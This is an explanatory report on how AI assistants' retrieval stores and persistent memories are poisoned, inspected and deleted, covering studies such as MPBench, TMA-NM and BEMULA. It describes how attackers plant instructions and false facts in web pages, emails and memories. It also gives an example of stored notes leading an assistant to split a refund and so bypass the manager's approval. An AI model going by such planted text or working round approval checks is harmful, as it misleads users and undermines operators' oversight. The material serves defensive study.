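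Deleting a record generally removes it from search results. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records by identifier in five database set-ups, and the deleted record was absent from the top 40 results in all 270 trials. Before checking, they waited at least two seconds with some cloud databases and five with another, because deletion in those databases isn't immediate.

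The data itself can last much longer, because databases often just mark a record as deleted and skip it in searches. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 records from ChromaDB, a widely used database for embeddings, and then recovered all 500 embeddings from the file on disk. A program can partly reconstruct text from its embedding, and the researchers used this to recover 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from deleted Wikipedia biographies. Recovering data from an old backup worked equally well.

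Removing a passage from search results is enough to stop the assistant from retrieving it, but a request to erase someone's records also requires making the stored copies unrecoverable. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting each embedding and destroying the key on deletion, which also makes copies in old backups unreadable. This fails if a copy of the key survives, and they found that ordinary deletion in a common database could leave one behind. Restoring a backup can also bring deleted documents back into use, so the operator should keep a list of deleted identifiers and repeat the deletions after every restore.

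### A company store and the open web

A company can decide who may add documents to its own store and require approval before they go live. One way to review new documents is to add them to a test copy of the index first. Software can then run last month's questions from the query log and list those for which a new document would enter the top k results. This takes little compute because no language model has to run. The shop's manager would see that the proposal would displace the returns policy, and could reject it or label it as a draft. Many stores have no approval step because they copy everything from a shared drive automatically. If the assistant can also save documents, the store becomes a form of persistent memory too.

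With live web search, outsiders control the documents. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes publishing a web page with false claims about his talent for eating hot dogs. Futurism reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claims, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report. These agents kept returning to the same few discussion threads and wiki pages, which almost anyone can edit. The researchers simulated a short addition to one such page by altering the search results before they reached the agent, leaving the real page unchanged. When the altered text reached the agent, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the product it promoted. The researchers couldn't run the full attack on commercial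 agents because those agents' searches happen on the provider's servers. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes a similar problem in scientific research, where one fabricated dataset led AI research agents to report false findings without any caveat in about half of the runs.

An operator can restrict searches to a list of approved sites, but this does not control what the sites' owners publish later. Excluding publicly editable pages stopped the attack that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied, but also made the reports worse.

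Web pages are also hard to audit afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues could automatically archive only 39 of the 87 official medical pages they used. If a page has changed since an assistant read it, the text the operator saved at the time may be the only reliable record. The operator can stop using the page but can't restore its earlier version for anyone else.

### What to monitor

When adding a document, the operator should record its source, author, version, hash and expiry date, and check it for hidden text or instructions addressed to an AI system. The operator should also look at any unusual burst of uploads on one subject, and at any new document that would enter the top k results for many past questions, whether or not its author meant harm.

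The operator can run a fixed set of questions through the retrieval system every night and send an alert whenever the selected passages change. Comparing the passages' identifiers and hashes is enough to catch changes caused by an edited document or a new ranking method. The operator can also watch for expired documents, passages that a user shouldn't be able to see, and one source that suddenly supplies a large share of the answers.

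Software can check whether the passages cited in an answer support its claims and whether important answers have changed since the last run. It should also repeat the harmful requests from the safety tests with documents in the context. One automated judge may not be enough to grade the responses. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three judges to grade the same answers to questions about fraud, one flagged 0.2% as harmful and another flagged 16.2%.

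## Persistent memory: what is written and who can inspect it

People write most of the documents in a retrieval store, but the system itself writes most of the records in a persistent memory, often while the user is focused on something else. The shop's assistant could therefore follow a policy that nobody at the shop adopted.

### From a remark to an answer

Suppose the shop's manager tells the assistant in March that the courier has been late twice, so perhaps the shop shouldn't promise next-day delivery for now. The assistant writes the note "The shop doesn't promise next-day delivery." The software stores the note with its date and an embedding for later searches. A background process later merges it with two other notes about delays into "Avoid promises about delivery." In June, a customer asks whether a coat will arrive by Saturday. The software retrieves the merged note, so the assistant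 declines to give a date, although the courier has been punctual since April.

The assistant left out the manager's "perhaps" and "for now" when it wrote the note, and the consolidation extended the note to all deliveries. An inspector who reads only the final version will find a clear instruction that the manager never gave.

Researchers have seen similar distortions in experiments. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. In another study, changing the order in which the software consolidated experiences could change an agent's later behaviour, even when each experience was valid. Most of the survey's authors work for MemTensor, a company that makes memory software.

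How easily anyone can check a memory depends partly on who wrote it. If a user types "remember that I'm vegetarian", they can compare the record with their request. With automatic extraction, the model selects which facts to save during a conversation, and the user may not know that it has saved anything. Background summaries are harder to trace because a process rewrites a profile using many old conversations, so one sentence may have dozens of sources. ChatGPT has used such a process, called "dreaming", since April 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Some agents keep notes in files that they edit as they work. Anyone with access can read these files, but unless the software keeps old versions, each edit destroys the record of what the notes contained before.

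### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

All three assistants let users read and correct at least some of what they store. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describe the controls for their products. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* covers facts that users ask Gemini to save. In November 2026, Google also began rolling out a broader Memory summary. Keverenge (2026) tried it for *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, as did Ellis (2026) for *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*.

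| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | A summary that may omit details; some accounts also have a list of saved memories | All entries, listed by topic | A summary sorted into categories |
| Edit | Correct the summary or a saved memory | Edit or delete any entry | Edit the summary or type a request |
| Export | None described | Included in data exports | None described |
| Switch off | For the account or a temporary chat | For the account or one chat | For the account or one chat |
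| Source shown | Under some answers, possibly incomplete | Links to past chats found by a search; none described for memory entries | A label under some answers, occasionally wrong |
| Edit history | On some plans | None described | Yes |

ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The memory summary may leave out some of this, so a user who reads all of it may still not know everything that could affect an answer. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the source in place. Switching memory off doesn't stop OpenAI from using some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

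Claude's memory became easier to inspect on July 10, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company replaced a summary that Claude rewrote daily with individual entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Since August 25, users have been able to edit or delete each entry under a list of topics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these entries as short files. A user can now correct one fact without changing the others, but a mistaken entry can affect the next conversation, which leaves less time to catch it. Deleting a chat also no longer removes what Claude learned from it.

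Gemini's summary includes information from connected apps as well as chats. Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the summary recorded this in English. After Ellis removed the fact, Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but its answers still mentioned that Ellis had changed something about cats. Ellis also asked the chatbot what it remembers and found the answers inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. Google officially limits the summary to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but both journalists could open it from outside the country on free accounts.

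Users can also keep a single conversation out of memory, but they need to choose the right option. Claude neither reads nor adds to memory in a chat that starts with memory off. Google explained in early 2026 that switching off personalisation for a Gemini chat didn't stop Gemini from using that chat to personalise later ones. To prevent that, the user had to use a temporary chat.

Administrators and users have different powers over memory. On Claude's business plans, an owner can switch memory off for everyone but can't open a member's entries, although the standard export of conversation history includes them. Enterprise logs record when an owner switches memory on or off for the organisation, but not when members edit their own entries. If an owner switches memory off, the entries remain in storage, and members can't view or delete them in their settings until it is on again. OpenAI lets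 workspace administrators manage memory settings and permissions, but its memory page doesn't specify whether they can read members' memories. Google doesn't let users with work or school accounts delete or switch off their own Gemini activity.

None of these documents describes a full record that links a user's original words to each later rewrite and to the answers that used that rewrite. An inspector could usually find out what an assistant remembers now, but might struggle to find out what it remembered when it gave a bad answer.

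### Text memory and vector memory

The records in these products are at least in ordinary language. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined memory as one of five sources of evidence about AI systems' behaviour. Drawing on published research and interviews with 25 experts, they found that text memory supports oversight, but that this support could weaken if future systems store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions.

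A vector memory is a set of numbers that the model uses directly. Unlike the embeddings in a retrieval store, it may not be linked to any readable passage. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, a system in which every new experience alters one table of numbers while the model's trained weights stay fixed. To correct a fact, an operator would need evidence of which past updates cause the system to recall it.

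Keeping a written copy alongside the numbers would help, but it might not be enough. Some systems save the intermediate results of processing a text to avoid processing it again. Lin and colleagues report that a model that reused such saved results could make a different decision from one that reread the same text. The saved results contained information that the visible text didn't, about the context in which the system had computed them.

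The institute's finding is a forecast based largely on expert judgement, and Taylor stresses that each particular way of losing oversight is uncertain. Still, it seems sensible for developers to follow the recommended precaution of keeping memories in text where possible, along with logs that let an investigator reproduce what happened. A company that adopts vector memory to save computing time should weigh that saving against the lost ability to read the memory.

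### Why readable notes can have surprising effects

The effect of a readable note can depend on the other notes loaded with it. Consider two in the shop's system:

- "Refunds under £50 don't need the manager's approval."
- "If a large refund fails, try sending it in smaller payments."

A reviewer could reasonably accept each note on its own, but together the notes might lead the assistant to send a £200 refund as five payments of £40, without approval. The result also depends on the customer's request, the available tools and the model, so the same notes could be harmless until the shop upgrades the model.

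Testing every combination is impossible. If the software loads 5 notes out of 200 for each answer, there are

200! / (5! × 195!) ≈ 2.5 billion

possible sets, before counting the different questions people might ask. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can drift because of many slightly biased memories, long before any one of them would alarm a safety filter. They also cite an attack in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called.

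Memories can also reinforce themselves. In simulated conversations that Lin and colleagues describe, agents repeated personal details from a user's profile, and the user's replies then strengthened the profile. An agent's ordinary accumulated experience can make it less safe even without an attacker.

The practical remedy is to compare the assistant's answers with and without the most important notes, including those the software usually loads together. This won't cover billions of combinations, but it could easily catch the refund problem if the test requests include a large refund that fails.

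### MPBench: planting memories in two agents

Memory poisoning means getting a system to store something that serves an attacker later. It needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the context every time the attacker wants it to work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) introduced MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases for such attacks.

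They tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, with default memory settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The imagined attacker could only place text in material the agent would read during a task, such as a web page, an email or a file. It couldn't edit the memory, see its contents or pose as the user.

The researchers distinguished four channels through which an agent writes to memory:

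1. An explicit instruction makes the agent store something.
2. The developer's standing instructions ask the agent to save useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
3. The agent summarises a long session into memory when its context is nearly full or the session ends.
4. The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

OpenClaw doesn't have the fourth channel. The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of cases in which the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in memory after the task. The retrieval success rate is the share of those successful cases in which the agent's response to a related request in a new session reflects the instruction. A separate language model judged both kinds of success, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

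| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
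| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The study's headline figure, an average attack success rate of 50.46%, is the midpoint between the two agents' averages and counts only what reached memory. The corresponding average for later use is 41.05%. We can estimate how often an attack succeeds from start to finish by multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results. This gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, a much larger difference than in their storage rates.

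The two agents use the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves information more readily and summarises sooner. It also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent searches it. These features help Hermes remember useful information, but they also help an attacker. An operator can therefore reduce the risk considerably by changing the memory settings, without waiting for a better model.

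These rates could be quite different for other models. For email, web browsing and the messaging program Slack, the researchers also gave the agent the attacker's text directly, labeled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

### Why prompt-injection detectors missed many attacks

Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to inspect the incoming text. It caught 67.67% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.00% of harmless examples. PIGuard wrongly flagged only 0.33% of harmless examples, but caught just 38.33% of attacks. The other two wrongly flagged 45.00% and 53.33% of harmless examples, too many for everyday use.

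These defences look for instructions to the model. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of the attacks with recognisable instruction patterns but only 42.50% of those without them. A false statement about company procedure can read exactly like a true one, with nothing in the wording to show that an outsider wrote it. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks lowered its overall detection rate to 61.60%. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection rate to 47.67%, but its false positive rate also rose, to 5.33%.

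A stronger detector might do somewhat better, but it can't check a plausible claim against the shop's real policy unless it has that policy. Dash and colleagues conclude that a defence should examine what the agent is about to store, where it came from and whether the agent has permission to store it.

### Checks before a memory takes effect

The simplest safeguard is for the software to ask the user to confirm a memory before saving it. The request should show the memory's exact wording, its source and any older memory it would replace. A casual "yes" in the conversation shouldn't count, since one of the MPBench attacks exploited such a reply. But people who see twenty of these requests a day will probably approve them without reading them, so it would be better to ask only about memories that came from outside material or that concern money, security or access to files.

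Claude uses a limited version of this. It stores information about topics such as health, religion or politics only if the user has turned on a setting. After that, a notice appears each time it saves something on these topics, but the user doesn't have to approve it. Claude does not save some information, including government ID numbers and criminal history, even if the user asks. These rules mainly protect privacy, and they would not stop Claude from saving a false delivery policy.

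Source labels record whether a note came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent's own reasoning or an outside document. They are useful only if software keeps them when it consolidates notes. If it merges the manager's remark with a claim from a web page, the new note needs both labels, or the web page's claim will appear to have come from the manager.

Once notes are labelled, the software can quarantine those from untrusted sources, keeping them out of the agent's context until somebody approves them. This can also hold back useful information, much of which comes from web pages and emails. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which penalising untrusted sources more heavily could restore an agent's accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

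The operator can instead let the agent read such notes but restrict what it may do based on them. A note from an email might help the shop's agent find a supplier's phone number, but a payment to a new bank account would still need approval. This limits the damage from a false note even if every earlier check missed it.

### Binding a memory to its origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a strict rule called TMA-NM. When the agent saves something, monitoring software outside the model labels it by the channel it arrived through. Information from the user or a trusted tool may support a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. The agent's own notes may inform its answers, and untrusted material can't authorise anything by itself.

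The label passes to everything the agent derives from the material. Suppose an email falsely announces that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent summarises the email in its own words, and weeks later it prepares a payment to the new account. A filter might treat the summary as an ordinary note by the agent, but under TMA-NM it is still untrusted. However many such emails repeat the account number, the monitor blocks the payment unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm the number or the user approves that exact payment.

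Louck tested this with eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Without a defence, the agents carried out 84% of the direct attacks and 68% of those in which the attacker disguised the information's origin, either through a summary by the agent, repetition by a trusted tool or several planted sources that agreed. A defence that scored each memory's content stopped the direct attacks but let through 68% of the disguised ones. One that traced how each memory was derived let through 47%. TMA-NM stopped them all and still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

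This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the labels are correct and that the attacker can't forge them or control the user's approvals. Louck also designed the benchmark, and within it the rule blocks the attacks by construction. The 0% therefore shows that the program applies its rule correctly, but it doesn't measure how often a real company would label its sources correctly. If an attacker controls a tool that the company trusts, the tool's output will carry the wrong label. Text that a user pastes in from a malicious website could also carry the wrong label, because it arrives through the user's channel.

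Louck used a program to check every reachable state of a small mathematical model, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no violation. A further argument, made partly by hand, extends this result to larger systems. These checks rely on the same assumption about labels.

TMA-NM also doesn't apply to ordinary answers, so a false memory could still lead the shop's assistant to tell a customer that a coat is waterproof when it isn't. The rule is most useful for agents that can pay, send or delete things, and an operator would need other checks on the advice an agent gives.

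### Central monitoring and private memories

A provider that could read every user's saved memories might notice that the same false bank account number had appeared in thousands of them in one afternoon. Each user would see only one plausible note. But memories can contain people's illnesses, family quarrels and plans to look for another job, and an employer with full access could learn things that employees never meant to share.

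Much of the monitoring doesn't require reading the text of the memories. For each write, the system could log the time, the type of source, the program that made the change and an identifier for the web page or email involved. A sudden rise in memories from one page would then justify an investigation, as would a memory that leads to an unusual payment. These records still reveal something about the user, so they need access limits and an expiry date.

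An investigator should read the text only as a separate step, for a stated reason, and should open only the affected entries. The system should record who opened them and tell the user, unless there is a good reason to delay telling them. Providers can also reduce the amount of sensitive text that could be exposed. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, which replaces sensitive details with placeholders on the user's device before sending the text to the provider, and keeps the key to the placeholders on the device.

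Users should be able to see their full memory entries, with sources and earlier versions, because they are best placed to notice that a note about them is wrong. They are less likely to notice a false note about a supplier or a security procedure. When a team shares a memory, the company can reasonably review such notes centrally, as it would any other document staff rely on, while leaving each employee's personal entries private.

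## Deleting a memory and what was made from it

People use "delete" and "forget" for at least four different operations. A stored memory looks much easier to remove than something a model has learned in its weights, because a person can find the sentence and erase it.

| Operation | What the software does | What may still affect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | Removes one entry from memory | Summaries, rules and skills made from it |
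| Mark it invalid | Keeps the entry with a label saying it no longer applies | The entry itself, if searches ignore the label |
| Restore a snapshot | Replaces the whole memory with an earlier copy | Anything outside the snapshot, such as documents or weights |
| Remove its influence | Makes the system behave as if it had never read the entry | Nothing within the system, if it works |

Only removing the influence makes a memory fully reversible. Restoring a snapshot can come close, but it also discards every good memory saved since.

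Consumer assistants divide deletion up further. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT users have to delete memories, chats, files and data from connected apps separately. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives examples of how this can leave information behind. ChatGPT repeated a fact right after being asked to forget it. Microsoft's Copilot said it would not retain a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, then mentioned it anyway because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting the prompts that mentioned Paris left replies that still revealed the user's location. These are single conversations, so they don't show how often this happens.

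### Records marked invalid but still in use

Many memory programs mark outdated records invalid but keep them, so that an auditor can later see what the agent had stored on a given date. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether agents stop acting on such records. They loaded five memory programs with an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a newer one that forbade it. In one scenario, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors. The researchers then asked an ordinary question, passed the retrieved records to a model and let it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They did this for nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

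The programs failed in three ways:

- **The revocation was never recorded.** When the researchers supplied the policies as plain text, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both without marking the old one.
- **The application couldn't see the revocation.** Zep marked some old policies internally but didn't pass the label on, so an application had no way to filter them out.
- **The search ignored the revocation.** Graphiti returned revoked records along with their labels. So did mem0 when the researchers switched off its default filter.

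The researchers tested how agents acted with Graphiti and unfiltered mem0, the two set-ups that returned both policies. Both set-ups ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti, 42.1% with unfiltered mem0, and 0% with mem0's filter back on.

The old policies probably ranked first because their wording was more absolute. For example, one used "must be blocked" where the new policy used "are monitored". The researchers wrote these policies themselves, so a company's real documents might rank differently.

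A more capable model might not solve the problem. The models received only the text of the records, without labels or dates, so they couldn't reliably tell which policy was current. Their rates of unsafe action ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, with no clear link to capability. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the overall rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%. Removing revoked records before the models read anything lowered it to zero.

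That filter needs a label, so Shen and colleagues also built a guard for programs that don't supply one. The guard sits between the agent and its memory. It first removes any record with a revocation label. Then, if two records on the same subject contradict each other, for instance by giving different numbers, it withholds the older one.

The guard's results were mixed when the policies arrived as plain text. With mem0, agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials. With Zep, unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315, partly because Zep splits one policy across several records, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked ones. With cognee, unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53, because some of the contradictions the guard found weren't between an old policy and its replacement. In the worst case, the guard withheld 6 of 15 current records.

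The guard also depends on dates. An early version estimated a record's age from its place in the search results. When the memory program supplied no dates, this version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. If the final version can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

Even a reliable filter can fail once an agent has acted on a revoked record and saved a note of what it did. The researchers saved agents' unsafe decisions in Graphiti as new records, then gave related tasks to other agents. The filter still removed the revoked policy, but these agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs because the saved decision had no revocation label. When Graphiti's own software selected what to save, it stored only 12% of the decisions, and agents took the unsafe action in 7.5% to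 12.8% of runs.

### From a false fact to a saved procedure

Suppose an email wrongly tells the shop's assistant that the courier doesn't insure parcels worth more than £100. The assistant saves this as a note. Over the next month, the software makes three more records from it:

- A summary: "Problems with the courier: late twice in March, poor insurance."
- A rule: "Split orders over £100 into several parcels."
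- A skill that divides a large order and books a separate collection for each parcel.

The manager discovers the mistake and deletes the note, but the assistant keeps splitting orders and the shop still pays for extra parcels. A search for "insurance" would find the summary but not the rule or the skill, since neither contains the word.

Experiments confirm that deleting the original often isn't enough. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, let the software copy it into a summary and then deleted the original record. A single direct question recovered the secret from a small Qwen model in about two thirds of cases, while matched agents that had never received the secret never produced it. This isn't very surprising, because the summary was a word-for-word copy. But they also tested a memory that held only the separate parts of a secret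 code and a public rule for joining them. Three models put the code back together in 62% to 99% of cases, a problem that searching the memory for the complete code would have missed.

Ordinary summaries leave out more. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 50 test conversations, a secret remained recoverable from summaries about 20% of the time. Deleting only the original did not clearly change this rate. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned conversation brought the rate to zero, as did deleting the secret from the summary or replacing it with a redaction mark.

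Searching for similar text is a poor way to find derived records. Ohrimenko tried deleting every message that resembled the unwanted fact. Removing enough messages to hide the fact also cut the accuracy of answers about other facts from 100% to 25.8%. A program called DeLLM instead keeps a provenance graph, which links each reply to the messages that were in the context when the model wrote it. Deleting a message also deletes every reply that drew on it, directly or through other replies. After these deletions, the model answered only 2.5% of questions about the deleted facts correctly, and its accuracy on other facts stayed at 100%.

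This method assumes that everything in the context influenced the reply. Most chat products include the recent conversation in the context for every reply, so deleting one early message would mean deleting everything after it. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five relevant messages, but this can leave out something useful. On one set of conversations, DeLLM's accuracy was 79%, compared with 84% for a model that received the whole history.

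### Repairing what is left

Deleting every derived record can also throw away useful work. The shop's summary was right about the late deliveries, and a skill may have taken many attempts to get right. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoRepair*, propose a way to keep what is still valid. When someone deletes or corrects a record, their software:

1. Follows the provenance links to find everything derived from the record.
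2. Takes all of it out of use at once.
3. Builds replacements from whatever evidence is still valid.
4. Tests the replacements and puts back only those that pass, provided that any repaired records they depend on have passed too.

In the shop, the software could rewrite the summary to mention only the late deliveries. Nothing else supports the rule about splitting orders, so the rule and the skill built on it would stay out of use.

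Repairs cost computing time, so the software chooses a set S of records that maximises

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ), summed over the records i in S

where wᵢ is the value of repairing record i, cᵢ is the cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. If S includes a record, it must also include every damaged record that the repair depends on. Suppose λ is 1, and repairing a skill is worth 5 and costs 2 but requires a repaired summary, which is worth 1 and costs 3. Repairing both gains (5 − 2) + (1 − 3) = 1, so the software repairs the summary even though that would be a loss by itself. The researchers show that a standard graph algorithm always finds the best set.

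In tests on records of agents' past work, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected records in use after a deletion, correction or change of tool. MemoRepair left none. This follows from its design as long as the provenance links are complete, because the software withdraws every record it can reach. It then restored over 91% as many records as an attempt to repair everything, using 57% to 76% of the resources. But many records could not be repaired. After deletions, it restored only 22.4% of the records it considered for repair in one dataset and 5.1% in the other.

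Even a few missing links make the method much less reliable. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use, and removing 5% raised this to 61.8%. One missing link can hide everything further down the chain. If the shop's software failed to record that the rule came from the note, it would miss both the rule and the skill.

### Running the session again

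An agent in the middle of a long task holds more than saved records. It also has the conversation so far, unfinished plans and intermediate results that the software keeps to save computing time. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, asked what it would take to return such an agent to the state it would have been in if it had never read a particular item. They describe a session as

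Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where Rₜ is the agent's whole working state after step t, oₜ is the new input at that step, and F is everything the model and its software do with them.

Suppose a false fact enters at step 40 of 100. The first 39 steps are the same with or without it, so an operator who saved the state after step 39 can restore that. Every later state may depend on the fact, because each one was computed from the one before. To find out what the state at step 100 would have been, the operator has to run steps 40 to 100 again without the fact. That makes 100 − 40 + 1 = 61 steps. In general, for an item that enters at step τ of T, exact removal takes at least

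T − τ + 1

recomputed steps in the worst case. Fewer might be enough if the software could prove that some part of a later state didn't depend on the item, but usually it can't.

The proof that replaying these steps restores exactly the right state relies on three assumptions:

- The model always gives the same output for the same state and input, which requires fixing any randomness.
- Apart from the unwanted item, all the inputs would have been the same.
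- The agent has done nothing in the outside world since step τ that can't be undone.

The second assumption is a problem for any agent that talks to people. If the shop's assistant had never read about the insurance, it would have written different messages, and customers would have replied differently. Replay works better for an agent that mostly reads files and calls tools, because the operator can store the results or rerun the tools in a copy of their earlier environment.

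Yao and colleagues compared several ways of forgetting in 280 test sessions with a small Llama model. When they deleted the item's memory record and let the session continue, the agent revealed the item in 86%, 100% and 97% of cases in the three groups of sessions, the same rates as when they did nothing. The item was still in the running conversation, so deletion may well work better in later sessions. Telling the agent to forget worked better at first, but in a follow-up test of six questions, including one that asked what it had been told to forget, every agent revealed the item at least once.

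Replaying the session from the point where the item entered eliminated the leaks. The agent then behaved just like one that had restarted without the item, and the software recomputed 133 tokens on average instead of 1,235.

Another test shows why searching an agent's answers for the deleted words isn't enough. A user ruled out one of two similar providers, then withdrew that preference. Agents that had never received the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the researchers removed the preference's wording from the whole session, the agent still avoided the provider every time, without ever giving the reason. After a replay, the rate was 32% again.

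### Asking an agent to forget

Many users will just ask the agent to forget something instead of looking for a delete button. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BEMULA, a benchmark for such requests. It contains 50 long invented conversations with 135 requests of six types: to forget a single fact, a combination of facts, a whole category such as medical information, a conclusion the agent could infer, everything from a certain period, or an old value that the user is replacing. Each conversation has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests. A system earns credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered the fact in that version.

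The researchers tested six memory systems, as well as models given the whole conversation, using up to three underlying models for each. No set-up fully satisfied more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most satisfied none. This standard is severe, since a system must pass every question about the request, resist five ways of extracting the fact and still remember several unrelated facts. But the systems also did poorly on simpler measures, passing between 7.1% and 53.6% of the direct questions about what they should have forgotten.

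Often a deletion request changed nothing in the memory store. Simple retrieval systems cannot act on the request and store it like any other message. SimpleMem condenses each part of a conversation once and never edits the result. LangMem could delete memories, but with one model it also removed facts that no one had asked it to delete, such as the user's street address. Some models that received the whole conversation answered "I don't have that information" even when asked about unrelated facts.

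Replacing an old value with a new one looked like the easiest kind of request, but the old value usually stayed in memory. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. The systems resisted at most 30.5% of attempts to extract the old one.

BEMULA doesn't test the delete buttons in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and its invented requests may be less clear than real ones. Even so, an agent's reply that it has forgotten something is very weak evidence that it has. A request to forget should start a separate deletion program, which shows the user what it is about to remove and asks for confirmation.

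### What to store before anyone asks

An operator can't reconstruct most of the evidence for a deletion afterwards. For each memory, the software should record the following from the start:

- an identifier, the source, the time and every later version;
- the records that were in the context when the software made it, and the records, skills and cached results made from it since;
- where its copies are, including search indexes and backups.

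To replay a session, the operator also needs regular snapshots and a log of the inputs and tool results after each one. The operator can check a deletion by comparing the system's behaviour with that of a copy that never had the memory. The tests should include indirect questions, as well as choices that the memory might affect.

The checking software can hide a failure. In one test by Saleh and colleagues, the software was set up to read answers in a different format from the one it had requested, so it scored a model's recovery of the secret as zero, although 77 of the model's 104 replies contained the secret.

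*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) warns that even when tests find no trace of the information in memory, prompts, adapters, skills and backups may still contain it. Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after later updates, because a component nobody cleaned can bring the information back. If any required check is missing, they would treat a claim of removal as unsupported, though not necessarily false.

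### Keeping history and erasing it

The records used to verify a deletion can contain the private fact the user wants deleted. The input log and any snapshot from before the deletion still include it. An operator who keeps these records can explain why the agent took an action, such as sending a payment, but hasn't erased the fact. If the operator destroys them, nobody can replay the session.

A false business fact rarely raises this conflict. The shop can keep the note about parcel insurance for years, as long as every search excludes it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every old version for auditors but leaves outdated ones out of ordinary searches.

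Hiding someone's medical history or home address from the agent isn't enough, because that doesn't protect it from a data breach or a curious employee. The operator should erase the text and everything derived from it, and keep only a record of when the deletion happened, the type of source, the identifiers of the affected records and the test results. Like other memory logs, this record needs access limits and an expiry date, because an entry showing that a user deleted twelve memories that came from a clinic's emails is itself sensitive.

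The operator may also want to recognise a deleted fact if it comes back, without keeping a readable copy. Saleh and colleagues store a fingerprint of the deleted text, computed with a secret key, and block any new memory that matches it. If the fingerprint were computed without a key, anyone could work out a short secret, such as a phone number, by computing the fingerprint of every possibility. The fingerprint matches only the exact text, so a paraphrase would not be blocked.

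Sometimes a private memory is also evidence, for example if it led an agent to send a confidential file to the wrong person. The operator could remove it from the agent's memory immediately and give investigators a sealed copy to be destroyed on a fixed date. After that date, the investigators could still prove that the memory existed and that the operator deleted it, but they couldn't check again whether it caused the mistake.

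## Installed tools, plugins and skills

The shop's assistant made its own order-splitting skill. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that tools an assistant makes for itself have no outside audit trail. But most tools and skills come from outside publishers.

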